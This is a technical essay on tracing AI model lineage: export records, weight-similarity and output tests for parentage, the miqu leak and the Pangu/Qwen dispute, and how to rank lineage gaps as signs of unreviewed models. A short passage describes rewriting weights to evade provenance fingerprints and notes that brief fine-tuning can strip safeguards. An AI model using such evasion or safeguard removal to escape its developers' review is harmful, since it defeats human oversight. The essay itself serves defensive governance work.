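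Each question had a record that could have answered it:

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Did the upload contain the wrong weights? | Tensor hashes from the end of training, to compare with a fresh download |
| Was the parent Llama 3 or Llama 3.1? | The training job's log, with the hash of the checkpoint it loaded |
| What was answering on the private interface? | The server's log of loaded weights, and a network log showing any requests to another company |
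| Which weights earned the announced scores? | An evaluation log with the weights' hash, the code version and the raw answers |
| Were the October weights the September ones? | A hash that an outsider received in September |

The last record would have been the most convincing, because the developers could have altered any log they kept themselves. Artificial Analysis could have checked the October download against a hash from September and repeated its tests. Similar scores would have been good evidence that the interface had run those weights.

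DeepInfra, a public host, did give customers a way to work out which upload had produced an answer. Its page *mattshumer/Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B* (2024) displays a 40-character version identifier and a time on 6 September. A safety team that tests a model through a colleague's private service is in the same position as Artificial Analysis was, and should ask for the hash before it starts.

### The miqu leak

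Around 28 January 2024, an unknown user named miqudev posted *miqu-1-70b* on Hugging Face. The model came in three versions at different precisions, from 25.5 to 48.8 GB, in a format for running models on ordinary computers. It performed unusually well, and people guessed from its name and prompt format that it came from the French company Mistral.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2. Mensch proposed an edit titled *Might consider attribution* to the model's page instead of demanding the model's removal.

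Mensch didn't say who lowered the precision. A commenter under the proposed edit wrote that Mistral had sent partners a quantised copy, and that somebody may have made the smaller versions from it. If so, Mistral could have recognised the largest file by its hash, provided it had kept the hash of what it sent and nobody had altered the file. But the hash wouldn't identify the customer if several had received the same file. A different watermark (a hidden pattern that identifies a copy) for each customer could do that, but Mensch didn't explain what Mistral's watermark contained.

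Other people soon built on the leaked copy. One user converted it back to 16-bit numbers, though this could not recover Mistral's original weights. The 120-layer model in *miqu 1 103b GGUF* was then made by stacking three overlapping 40-layer blocks from that conversion, so 40 of the original 80 layers appear twice. On the model's page, a hobbyist credited the unreleased Mistral model, the leaked copy, the 16-bit conversion and the merging tool, which is a fuller lineage than many official releases have.

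A company can also export files by accident. Winkler reports in *Innovative and almost completely open-source* that shortly before Nvidia released its Nemotron 3 Nano model on 15 December 2025, an employee mistakenly uploaded the model's parent folder to Hugging Face, and a Reddit user noticed. Winkler mentions this only in passing and doesn't list the folder's contents. A parent folder can hold abandoned checkpoints next to the approved one, in which case a single wrong path would export them all.

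### Recording exports and checking copies

The simplest remedy is to make every export a recorded job. A developer can do this with a wrapper, a command that runs whatever script the researcher supplies and records the hashes of the input and output files. Allowing only one official converter would encourage researchers to work around it, because they need unusual formats and new tools. The wrapper would also require the researcher to name the recipient, and would send the file only if an approval covers that use. Reviewers have approved chat-2000 only for staff, so the wrapper would not send it to anyone else.

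Once they had approved the partner's test, the wrapper could write this manifest:

```
export       77
source       chat-2000, hash 7be2...
adapter      support-3, hash 51d0..., full strength
steps        join slices, convert, merge adapter, lower to 5 bits
tool         llama.cpp b3671
recipient    Partner A, for tests by its own staff
decision     approval 212
```

The researcher has to wait a few minutes for hashing and fill in two or three fields. Somebody also has to maintain the wrapper. The wrapper can't record what happens inside a script, so the entry would be incomplete if the script downloaded another model while running. Anyone who can read the weights can also copy them without using the wrapper.

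A manifest inside the file is harder to lose than one beside it, since people often copy the weights and leave the other files behind. Common formats for model weights have room for a manifest, and adding one takes researchers almost no effort. The registry has to store the finished file's hash separately, because adding the hash to the file would change the file. The next conversion tool may drop the manifest, and anyone can edit it. A digital signature over the manifest and the tensor hashes would expose an edit or a manifest moved to different weights, but it can't stop somebody from deleting the manifest. A list of parents and datasets may also reveal more to a partner than the developer intended. The developer can avoid this by putting only the export number in the file and keeping the details in its registry.

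**Limiting who can read raw weights** stops people from bypassing the wrapper. Most staff can use a model through an internal service without handling its files. The limit mainly affects researchers who study a model's internals or debug its training, because they need the weights themselves. They could work on machines that have the weights but can't send files out, though this makes small experiments slower and collaboration with outsiders harder. These restrictions are probably not worth the trouble for old or weak models.

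A developer can also give partners access to a service instead of a copy of the model. Under that arrangement, Mistral's customer would have had no file to post. Unauthorized users can still gain access to a service, however. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating unauthorized use of Mythos, a model it had restricted to about 40 technology companies. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that members of a private online forum had reached it through a system for Anthropic's outside vendors. The developer can cut off such access once it notices, which it can't do with a copied file.

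The last remedy is to check files on arrival. After publishing a model or sending it to a partner, the developer should download it again, compare the hashes and run a short test. In the Reflection case, this would probably have caught a bad upload before the announcement. leafspark's *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B*, a copy of Reflection, takes up 141 GB, so downloading it would take about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second. The test is needed as well as the hashes because comparing the weights alone would miss some changes. This copy's history, for example, includes a later change to enforce a system message (standing instructions to the model) for a leaderboard's evaluation.

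Files that come back from partners need a similar check before anyone trains on them. If a file's hash matches a recorded export, the registry can restore the link automatically. If it doesn't, the file should wait in a separate storage area until someone declares where it came from. Researchers will find this annoying when the partner has only changed the format, so the developer should ask partners to return their conversion settings with the file.

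Some copies never return to the developer, but it can search public hubs for the file hashes of everything it has exported. This search takes none of researchers' time and would find a file reposted unchanged under a new name, though it would miss a file that someone had converted to another precision, as happened with miqu.

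## Inferring missing parentage from the weights

When a file has no manifest, no job on record and no matching hash, a developer can still compare its weights with those of known checkpoints. The file side-800 from the earlier example is in this position, as are most models on Hugging Face, where the parent field is usually blank.

### Why a child's weights resemble its parent's

Fine-tuning begins with the parent's weights and usually changes each one only slightly, so the child's weights stay close to the parent's. Two models trained from scratch, starting from different random weights, have no such resemblance, even if they have the same design and were trained on the same text.

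The resemblance can survive long training because fine-tuning tends to leave a network's hidden units in the same order. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of these units, and their order is arbitrary. Two separately trained models might each develop a unit that responds to dates, but in different positions. Fine-tuning does not tend to move that unit, because its position makes no difference to the model's answers. If thousands of units in one model each resemble the unit in the same position in another, the models almost certainly share an ancestor.

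*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument. Some changes to the weights don't affect the model's output, so they don't affect its training error either. The gradient, which the optimizer uses to adjust the weights, is therefore zero in those directions, and training doesn't move the model along them. This holds exactly only for idealized training with certain optimizers. AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, doesn't quite meet the conditions, but Zhang and Goldstein still found very strong matches after models were trained with it on trillions of additional tokens.

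### Rebuilding a family tree

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) introduced the task of recovering a whole family tree from weights alone. Its method first measures the distance between every pair of models. For each layer, it squares the differences between corresponding weights, adds them up and takes the square root. It then averages the results over all layers. In a tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent-child links separating two models.

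Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish a parent from its child. To tell them apart, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, which measures how much of the weights' spread comes from extreme values. For a layer with weights w and mean μ, it is the average of (w − μ)⁴ divided by the square of the average of (w − μ)². They found that kurtosis rises during broad training, such as pretraining, and falls during fine-tuning on a narrow task. Among fine-tuned relatives, the model with the highest kurtosis is therefore probably the oldest.

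The last step finds a minimum directed spanning tree, which is the set of parent-child links that connects every model to a single root with the lowest total score. A link's score is the distance between the two models, plus a penalty of 0.3 times the average distance if the supposed parent has lower kurtosis than the child.

Suppose somebody finds base-90k, chat-2000 and chat-2500 on an old disk, under the names A, B and C. In this invented example, the distances are 10 from A to B, 3 from B to C and 11 from A to C. The kurtosis scores are 9.0 for A, 8.2 for B and 8.0 for C. The method's formula gives an average distance of 5.33, because it counts each pair in both directions and divides by the square of the number of models: 48 / 9. The penalty is then 1.6. Three models can form nine different trees, including these five:

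| Tree | Cost |
|---|---|
| A → B → C | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| B → A and B → C | 11.6 + 3 = 14.6 |
| A → C → B | 11 + 4.6 = 15.6 |
| C → B → A | 4.6 + 11.6 = 16.2 |
| A → B and A → C | 10 + 11 = 21 |

The lowest-scoring tree is the correct one. The distances show that B belongs between A and C, and kurtosis determines which end is the root. If B's kurtosis had been slightly higher than A's, the lowest-scoring tree would have made B the parent of both other models. Anyone tracing a fault in chat-2000 would then have quarantined base-90k by mistake. If B had been missing from the disk, the method would have linked A directly to C, with no sign that it had skipped a generation.

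Horwitz and colleagues tested the method mainly on image models, in groups of 105 models from five trees. It recovered 94% of the links, including their direction, when every model was fully fine-tuned. For a mixture of full fine-tuning and adapters, accuracy was 90% within each tree and 83% for the group as a whole. In a larger tree of 121 models and five generations, it was 79%. On five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method got one link wrong: it identified version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3, when the two are siblings.

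The user has to state whether each model came from broad or narrow training, because the kurtosis signal reverses between the two. A developer usually knows this from the type of job, but may not know it for a stray file. The method also gives each model only one parent, so it would miss one of the parents of mix-1. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of compute in a large registry, since 10,000 checkpoints make about 50 million pairs.

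### Testing for a shared origin

A tree-building method has to place every model somewhere in the tree, but a statistical test can measure how surprising a resemblance would be if two models were unrelated. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, start by assuming that both models began from independent random weights. They shuffle the units of one model 99 times and measure how similar each shuffled copy is to the other model. If the models are independent, the original order is no more likely to match best than any of the shuffled ones, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. When it does match best, the p-value (the chance of a result this strong if the models were unrelated) is 0.01.

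A faster version matches each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model, then checks whether the matched units come in the same order. This can give far smaller p-values. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had trained on an additional 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of its ancestor's training.

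The team also checked for false alarms by training two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starting weights. It ran four tests at each of four points in training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests. The method confirmed that miqu, the leaked Mistral model, shares an origin with Llama 2 70B, as Mistral's chief executive had said.

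A more flexible version compares how the units respond to text and works on models of different sizes. With it, Zhu and colleagues identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were the starting point for each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. This version's p-values have no mathematical guarantee, though they behaved as expected on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use a measure called a centered residual signature. Each block of a typical language model adds a correction to its input. Thakur and Khoury multiply the matrices at the block's two ends to get M = W_out W_in. In trained models, M tends to contain a multiple of the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), whatever the model's origin. They remove this shared part:

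R = M − (tr(M) / d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries and d is the number of rows. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are orthogonal.

Thakur and Khoury tested the score on 52 pairs of very small networks and 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters. Every related pair scored above every unrelated one. But plain cosine similarity between the weights also perfectly separated related from unrelated pairs in both sets, so the benchmarks were too easy to show a benefit from the score's extra steps.

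They then compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models of the same dimensions:

| Model | Relation to Llama 2 7B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Descendant | 0.995 |
| Vicuna 7B | Descendant | 0.996 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Descendant after long further training | 0.336 |
| Seven others | Independently trained | 0.0004 or lower |

Seven unrelated models are a small sample for setting a threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among them, an eighth unrelated model has up to a one in eight chance of exceeding it, assuming all eight are comparable. The p-value for CodeLlama is therefore 0.125, even though its score is more than 800 times the threshold. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by generating their comparisons from the model itself.

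A method with high overall accuracy can also miss many related pairs when false alarms must be rare. Zhang and Goldstein compared five methods on the LeaFBench benchmark and reported accuracies from 81.2% to 100%, with their own method scoring highest. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag only 1% of unrelated pairs as related, the weakest method found 37.4% of the related pairs.

### Graded verdicts and merged models

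*modelDNA* describes a tool, released in July 2026, that a reviewer can run on a laptop. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the tool reads 100 to 300 MB of a roughly 15 GB file. It selects weights based on each tensor's role, layer and size, so it samples the same positions in every model of the same shape.

The tool compares four features of the models: the spread of the weights in each layer, the short vectors that rescale each layer's signals, the sampled weights, and the largest singular values of some matrices (which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs). It combines these into a probability and returns one of eight verdicts, such as exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, likely merge or insufficient evidence. It names a parent only if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports that the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

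The main test used 13 public models whose publishers had documented their parents. The tool picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 models and raised no false alarms on 107 wrong pairings. The highest-scoring wrong pairing reached 0.66, so the band for inconclusive results was useful. Even if the cases were independent, these results would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 3% and a miss rate of about 20%.

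The tool identifies a model's parent more reliably than it identifies how the model was derived from that parent. It labelled one fine-tuned model a quantized copy because its sampled weights had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with those of its parent. This would be a serious error for a developer that has approved conversions in advance but not further training. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can remove a model's safeguards, and such a short training run might look like a change of precision. At 4 bits or fewer, the tool can make the opposite error and label a quantized copy a fine-tune. To confirm a conversion, reviewers should repeat it and compare the hashes.

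*modelDNA* also addresses merged models, which Horwitz and colleagues left mostly for later work. Many merging methods take a weighted average of the parents. If mix-1 is 60% chat-2000 and 40% side-800, a weight that is 0.30 in chat-2000 and 0.20 in side-800 will be 0.26 in mix-1. The tool works backwards from hundreds of thousands of such weights to find the best-fitting shares, which must add up to one.

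For Monarch-7B, a merge with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it did not certify the model as a merge, partly because two of the parents were nearly the same. The estimates also depend on which candidate parents are listed. When the tool's developers replaced a model's true parent with its grandparents on the list, one grandparent received a share of 0.44. Leaving side-800 off the list for mix-1 could therefore produce a believable but wrong recipe.

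If somebody has deleted side-800 but the merge job recorded the shares, the developer may be able to reconstruct side-800 by subtraction. In the example, (0.26 − 0.6 × 0.30) / 0.4 gives 0.20. This works only for a simple weighted average, and it multiplies any rounding error in mix-1 by 2.5.

### Using likelihoods

A reviewer may have access to a model only through a service, without its weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, TRACE, for services that report the probability the model assigns to a given answer. Fine-tuning on a task makes the answers in the training examples more probable, and later descendants keep much of that increase. A child's probabilities should therefore differ from its true parent's on only one task, the one it was just fine-tuned on.

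TRACE takes the largest rise in log-probability across all tasks. It then subtracts either the second-largest rise or the size of the largest fall, whichever is greater. Suppose a team trains a base model on maths, then trains the result on translation:

| Possible parent → child | Change on maths | Change on translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → maths model | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maths model → translation model | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
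| Base → translation model | +0.5 | +0.6 | 0.1 |
| Translation model → maths model | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The two true links have the highest scores. A tree-building algorithm then chooses the links with the highest total.

Ogawa and colleagues tested TRACE on 25 trees of seven or nine models each. It found the right parent for 74% of models when given the original training examples, but only 55.8% when given new examples of the same tasks. Random guessing would be right about one time in six. In the same trees, comparing distances between the weights revealed every link, but not which model was the parent. A developer that has the weights should therefore use them to find the links, and might use likelihoods as further evidence of which model came first.

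TRACE also requires a list of every fine-tuning task and a complete set of models. The second requirement is a problem because the missing model is often the one the reviewer is looking for. The formula can also fail when models are trained repeatedly on the same data. If chat-2000 is 0.50 better than base-90k on the training conversations and chat-2500 is 0.55 better, the link from the base to chat-2500 scores 0.55, while the true link from chat-2000 scores only 0.05, so the method would make both chat models direct children of the base.

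### Using outputs alone

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that works even when a service returns only text. The test sends the same random fragments of text to a suspected parent and child and counts how often both produce the same next token. It also measures how often the suspected child agrees with a set of control models that are not its ancestors. It reports a model as the parent only if the child agrees with that model significantly more often than with every control.

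On two benchmarks with over 600 models in total, using 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80 to 90% of the true parents (recall), and 90 to 95% of the parents it reported were correct (precision).

More prompts increased recall but lowered precision, which was about 95% with up to 1,000 prompts. Precision fell because a larger sample can reveal small, real similarities unrelated to ancestry. Suppose a model agrees with an unrelated model on 53% of prompts and with the closest control on 50%. If there were no true difference, a gap that large would appear about 9% of the time with 1,000 prompts, but only 1% of the time with 3,000. The similarity would therefore be statistically significant in the larger test, although it might exist only because both models learned from similar text.

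The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other, which included many specialized models. If a reviewer compares a coding model only with general chat models, any other coding model can look like its parent. A developer checking a partner's service should therefore include controls trained for the same purpose, and treat a match as a reason to request a hash of the weights.

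### Distilled and disguised models

None of the weight comparisons can link copy-1 to chat-2000, because copy-1 started from new random weights and learned to imitate chat-2000. In Thakur and Khoury's language-model benchmark, distilled models scored 0.002 on average against their teachers, and independently trained models scored 0.003. Both results are correct, because neither group inherited any weights. But a reviewer tracing a fault also needs to find copy-1.

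Similar outputs aren't reliable evidence of parentage either. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's outputs were more similar to those of Amber, an unrelated model, than to those of its own descendant, CodeLlama. Developers therefore have to record distillation when it happens. Weight tests can still help afterwards by showing whether a student and its teacher began from the same weights, which matters because hidden traits seem to pass most easily between models that did.

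People who want to hide a model's origin can also rewrite its weights in ways that weaken some of these signals. Thakur and Khoury's score was unaffected by some rewrites that left a model's answers the same, while several simpler measures failed. But when they tried to suppress the signal in small networks, the score fell to about the level of unrelated models, and the networks lost only a little performance. *modelDNA* combines different signals to make evasion harder, but its documentation doesn't claim to catch a determined adversary. A "no match" result should therefore never be enough to clear a suspicious file.

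### Telling neighbouring checkpoints apart

Most of these benchmarks measure whether two models are related. Two models from the same developer often will be, because many of a developer's models descend from the same few pretraining runs. A test of side-800 might correctly return thousands of relatives, but the reviewer needs to know which run produced side-800 and at what step, particularly if a fault entered that run at step 1,200.

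Separate fine-tuning runs may leave measurable differences even when their settings are the same. When Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of an image model in the same way but with different random seeds, each copy was closer to the parent than to the other two. However, the error with Stable Diffusion involved two neighbouring versions, and *modelDNA* reports a tie when two candidates from the same family have probabilities within 0.03 of each other.

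A reviewer investigating side-800 could first use file dates and the job list to narrow the search to a few dozen runs. If the run that produced chat-2000 also saved checkpoints at steps 500, 1,000 and 1,500, side-800 should be closer to the first two than to the third, and much further from checkpoints of other runs. That pattern would be good evidence that side-800 came from before the fault. However, none of these studies tested such a search, and it wouldn't work if the run had kept only its final checkpoint.

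A developer can test a method for inferring parentage on its own models. It could take 500 checkpoints with reliable job logs, hide their parent fields, and count how often the method identifies the right parent. It should repeat the test with the true parent removed from the candidates, because a useful method must also detect when none of them is the parent. The sample should include abandoned experiments and merges as well as main releases.

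The registry should store the result as an inferred link, along with the method, the score and the second-best candidate. Like a link inferred from file paths, it can justify a quarantine but should not extend an approval.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A public dispute in 2025 shows how hard it can be to interpret a high similarity score. On 30 June, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. On 4 July, a group called HonestAGI argued in an analysis published on GitHub that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

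In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), Yoon, Chun and colleagues measure the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices in every layer (attention is the part of the model that relates words to one another). This gives each model four curves from the first layer to the last. They rescale the curves and calculate how closely they correlate between pairs of models. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

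Pangu, unlike Qwen2.5-14B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Yoon and colleagues proposed that Huawei had expanded Qwen2.5-14B into Pangu and continued training it. They pointed to a documented case in which Alibaba had expanded one of its own models this way and the curves had stayed similar. They also found close similarities between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B outside the attention matrices. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the accusers also cited a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

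Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had important innovations of its own (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had properly licensed and marked the open-source code it used. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* also reports that Huawei acknowledged using other open-source code. That could explain the copyright notice, since a company can reuse another's code without reusing its weights.

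The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained available. *modelDNA* states that no neutral party could rerun the calculations in the dispute. That seems overstated, because both models' weights were public.

The correlation was a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that Huawei copied the weights. Each curve reduces billions of weights to one number per layer, and two developers with similar designs and training methods might produce similar curves. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, not far below the disputed 0.927. Their documented examples show that the curves can survive fine-tuning and expansion, but they don't show how often unrelated models match this closely.

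A test that matched individual units and had a known false-alarm rate would have been more convincing. An early checkpoint from Huawei's training run would have been better still. The first checkpoint should have been close to random weights if Huawei had trained Pangu from scratch, and much closer to Qwen than the released model was if Huawei had started from Qwen.

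## How strongly a lineage gap points to a missing review

A developer may search the job logs, compare the weights, and still not know where a checkpoint came from. Somebody may have put it into use without a review, or reviewers may have examined it thoroughly and an engineer left the parent field blank. To judge which is more likely, the developer needs to know how common lineage gaps are among unreviewed models and among reviewed ones.

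### From a gap to a probability

Bayes' rule combines those two rates with the share of models that are unreviewed:

```
odds that a checkpoint with a gap is unreviewed
    = odds that any checkpoint is unreviewed
      × (gap rate among unreviewed checkpoints
         ÷ gap rate among the others)
```

In this invented example, a developer has 10,000 checkpoints, and 100 of them are unreviewed, meaning that they are in a use that requires a review they haven't had. The starting odds are therefore 1 to 99. If 80% of the unreviewed checkpoints have gaps and 25% of the others do too, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.25 = 3.2. A gap raises the odds to 3.2 to 99, or a probability of about 3%. The table shows the same calculation as counts, with two variations:

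| Case | Unreviewed, with a gap | Others with a gap | Total flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor records (25% of the others have gaps) | 80 | 2,475 | 2,555 | 3% |
| Good records (1% of the others have gaps) | 80 | 99 | 179 | 45% |
| Good records, but most unreviewed models have plausible false entries | 20 | 99 | 119 | 17% |

The first two searches find the same 80 unreviewed models, and the second is far more useful only because engineers kept better records of the other checkpoints. Half the flags would be right only if fewer than about 0.8% of those other checkpoints had gaps. If gaps were as common as measured on Hugging Face, where about three-quarters of repositories have no usable parent information, a gap would hardly change the odds that a model was unreviewed.

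In the third case, the search misses 80 unreviewed models, and a complete record lowers the chance that a checkpoint is unreviewed only from 1% to 0.8%.

Automatic logging can give reviewed and unreviewed models about the same rate of lineage gaps, even when no entries are false. A gap is then almost no evidence of whether a review took place.

Computer security has had this problem for decades. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that a useful intrusion detector needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his medical example, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. If 10,000 people took the test, about 100 healthy people would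 test positive, along with at most one who is ill.

Researchers studying the Linux kernel have also treated a missing record as evidence. Kernel developers are supposed to discuss each change on a public mailing list before it goes in. *The Sound of Silence* (Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues, 2020) compared seven months of messages with 30,396 changes and found no matching discussion for 1,240 of them, about 4%. The researchers set aside 112 that reversed earlier changes or came from the project's owner, then searched the remaining 1,128 by hand for security fixes that maintainers had handled in private. They found 29, or 2.6%.

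Some of the other gaps arose because the matching program failed or the discussion was older than the archive. In other cases, the developer had skipped the public list. The 29 security fixes had no public record, but their developers had discussed them on a private list or sent them directly to a maintainer, so it would also have been wrong to treat these gaps as missing reviews.

### Google's 3,000 pipelines

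A simpler search would flag every checkpoint that has no approval, and there could be many. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) analysed the recorded lineage of 3,000 machine-learning pipelines at Google, which trained over 450,000 models in about four months. On average, each pipeline updated its models seven times a day, and some trained close to a thousand models a day.

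Only about one retraining in four led to a deployment. Elsewhere, the study reports that about 80% of models were never deployed, which would mean that one in five was. The difference may come from averaging over pipelines in one case and over models in the other. The reasons for not deploying a model were mostly ordinary. It might be no better than the last one or fail an automatic check, or the system might limit how often it replaced the running model.

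At a rate of 80%, about 360,000 models went undeployed in 130 days, or nearly 2,800 a day. If each had triggered a flag that took five minutes to check, Google would have needed about 40 full-time people to check them all. Hardly any of those checks would have found a missed review, because a model that nobody deploys usually doesn't need one.

The true share across the company was probably higher still, because Xin and colleagues left out experiments that never produced a deployed model. They included only pipelines that had trained at least one model and deployed at least one outside the pipeline. The study measured deployment rather than approval, and only about half the pipelines had automatic checks that could block a bad model. It also didn't measure how many records had gaps.

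These pipelines served products such as advertising and video recommendations, and many trained fairly simple models. Newer evidence from language-model development supports the same conclusion. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a cluster of 800 GPUs that a single project used for continued pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation. Most of the jobs were small, and many of the checkpoints that such jobs save will probably never receive or need approval.

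An undeployed model can still matter to a lineage search. Some of Google's pipelines started each training run from an earlier model's weights, so a model that never reached users could be the parent of one that did. A developer should therefore keep an undeployed model's record but not ask reviewers to examine it until one of the model's descendants goes into use.

### Making a gap more informative

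The most effective step is to search only models in use. Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 checkpoints in the example are in a use that requires a review. By definition, these include all 100 unreviewed models. If 25% of the other 300 have gaps, the search returns 80 unreviewed models and 75 reviewed ones, so 52% of the flagged models are unreviewed, up from 3%. The improvement comes from excluding the 9,600 checkpoints that didn't need a review, with no change to the records themselves.

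The developer needs a complete list of running models to check against the approvals. After that check, lineage gaps matter most for models whose approval depends on descent from an approved parent.

Old records need a separate search. If the registry made the parent field compulsory only last year, a blank is normal in a record from three years ago but needs explaining in one from last week. In the original example, 2,400 of the 2,475 ordinary gaps might be in old records, with the 80 unreviewed models split evenly between old and new. A gap would then indicate an unreviewed model 35% of the time in a new record and less than 2% of the time in an old one. The developer still has to check the old records, because they include 40 unreviewed models, but it can do so as a clean-up project instead of treating each gap as an alarm.

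Marine researchers have used a similar approach to find fishing vessels that deliberately switched off their tracking devices. Signals also disappear for technical reasons, such as poor satellite reception or interference in crowded waters. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, therefore considered only gaps of at least 12 hours, more than 50 nautical miles from shore and in areas with good reception. They tested their rule for spotting deliberate gaps against labelled cases. The rule was right about 86% of the gaps it classified as deliberate, and it wrongly flagged 3.72% of the gaps that were not deliberate. The study's combined accuracy score implies that the rule found only about half of the deliberate gaps. The equivalent for checkpoints would be to start with jobs whose software reliably records the parent.

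A developer can estimate its ordinary gap rate by auditing a random sample of models it knows were reviewed. If 10 out of 200 have gaps, the estimate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%. In the example with 10,000 checkpoints, that range would put the share of correct flags between 8% and 25%. The audit should use the same definition of a gap as the search. If the developer fills some gaps by comparing weights, it should do the same in the audit, because those comparisons also introduce errors.

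The gap rate among unreviewed models is harder to measure, because the developer doesn't know which models went unreviewed. It can estimate the rate by choosing models in use at random and investigating each one fully, whether or not its record has a gap. If the developer investigates only models with gaps, it won't learn how many unreviewed models have records without gaps.

### Which gaps to investigate first

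Even a good search will usually return more gaps than a team can investigate at once, so the order of investigation matters. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested ways of ranking security alerts on eight datasets. On data it hadn't been tuned on, their best method ranked a random true alert above a random false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for sorting by each alert's severity level and 50% for chance.

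One dataset had 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones. The top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of the true alerts, compared with an average of 28.6 when the alerts were sorted by severity. Ranking therefore saved the analysts from reading the other 8,267 alerts. But only 4.7% of the about 919 alerts in the top tenth were true, so any one of them was still probably false.

The most useful single signal was the number of different kinds of alert affecting the same machine within an hour. Rarity alone did no better than chance. Most of the datasets came from simulated networks, and nobody has run the same test on checkpoints. It still seems sensible to prioritize a model with several unrelated problems, such as a missing parent, an evaluation result with no hash and an unfamiliar account loading the weights. Problems with a common cause should count once, so if one training run saved 500 checkpoints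 with the same blank field, a reviewer should get them as a single case.

Ranking also has to account for how much harm a missed review could do. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes Microsoft's system for ordering security incidents. The system ranks incidents without trying to decide whether each one is real, because a real incident may be trivial and an unconfirmed one may be urgent if it affects a critical machine. In a review covering 1,000 customer organizations, experts agreed with 92.8% of the system's choices for the top ten places. The system also shows which factors contributed most to each score, and a similar display would help a checkpoint reviewer see why a model is at the top of the list.

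The two main factors in ranking gaps are what the model can do and what it can reach. A gap in the record of a capable model that can edit the company's code should rank above one for a small classifier that sorts support tickets, even if the classifier is more likely to be unreviewed. Training compute is a rough guide to capability. On the SAKURAONE cluster, a few large jobs accounted for most of the GPU time, so sorting by compute would quickly produce a short list. But a fine-tuning job that uses little compute can remove a powerful model's safeguards, so the ranking should use the total compute behind the model's weights, not only that of its last job. If the gap hides the parent model, the ranking can use the model's size and a quick capability test instead.

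### Blocking or investigating

A developer that finds a gap can block the model until somebody explains the gap, or let the model run while somebody investigates. In the example with 400 models in use, blocking would stop 155 models at once, including 75 that had been properly reviewed. It would also leave 20 unreviewed models running because their records are complete. Investigating would leave all 155 running at first, and at five cases a day, the last unreviewed model among them could run for another 31 working days.

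Hospitals have tried both warnings and near-complete blocks in software that alerts doctors to dangerous prescriptions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites earlier work in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. It also cites a stricter alert, close to a complete block, that caused clinically important delays in treatment.

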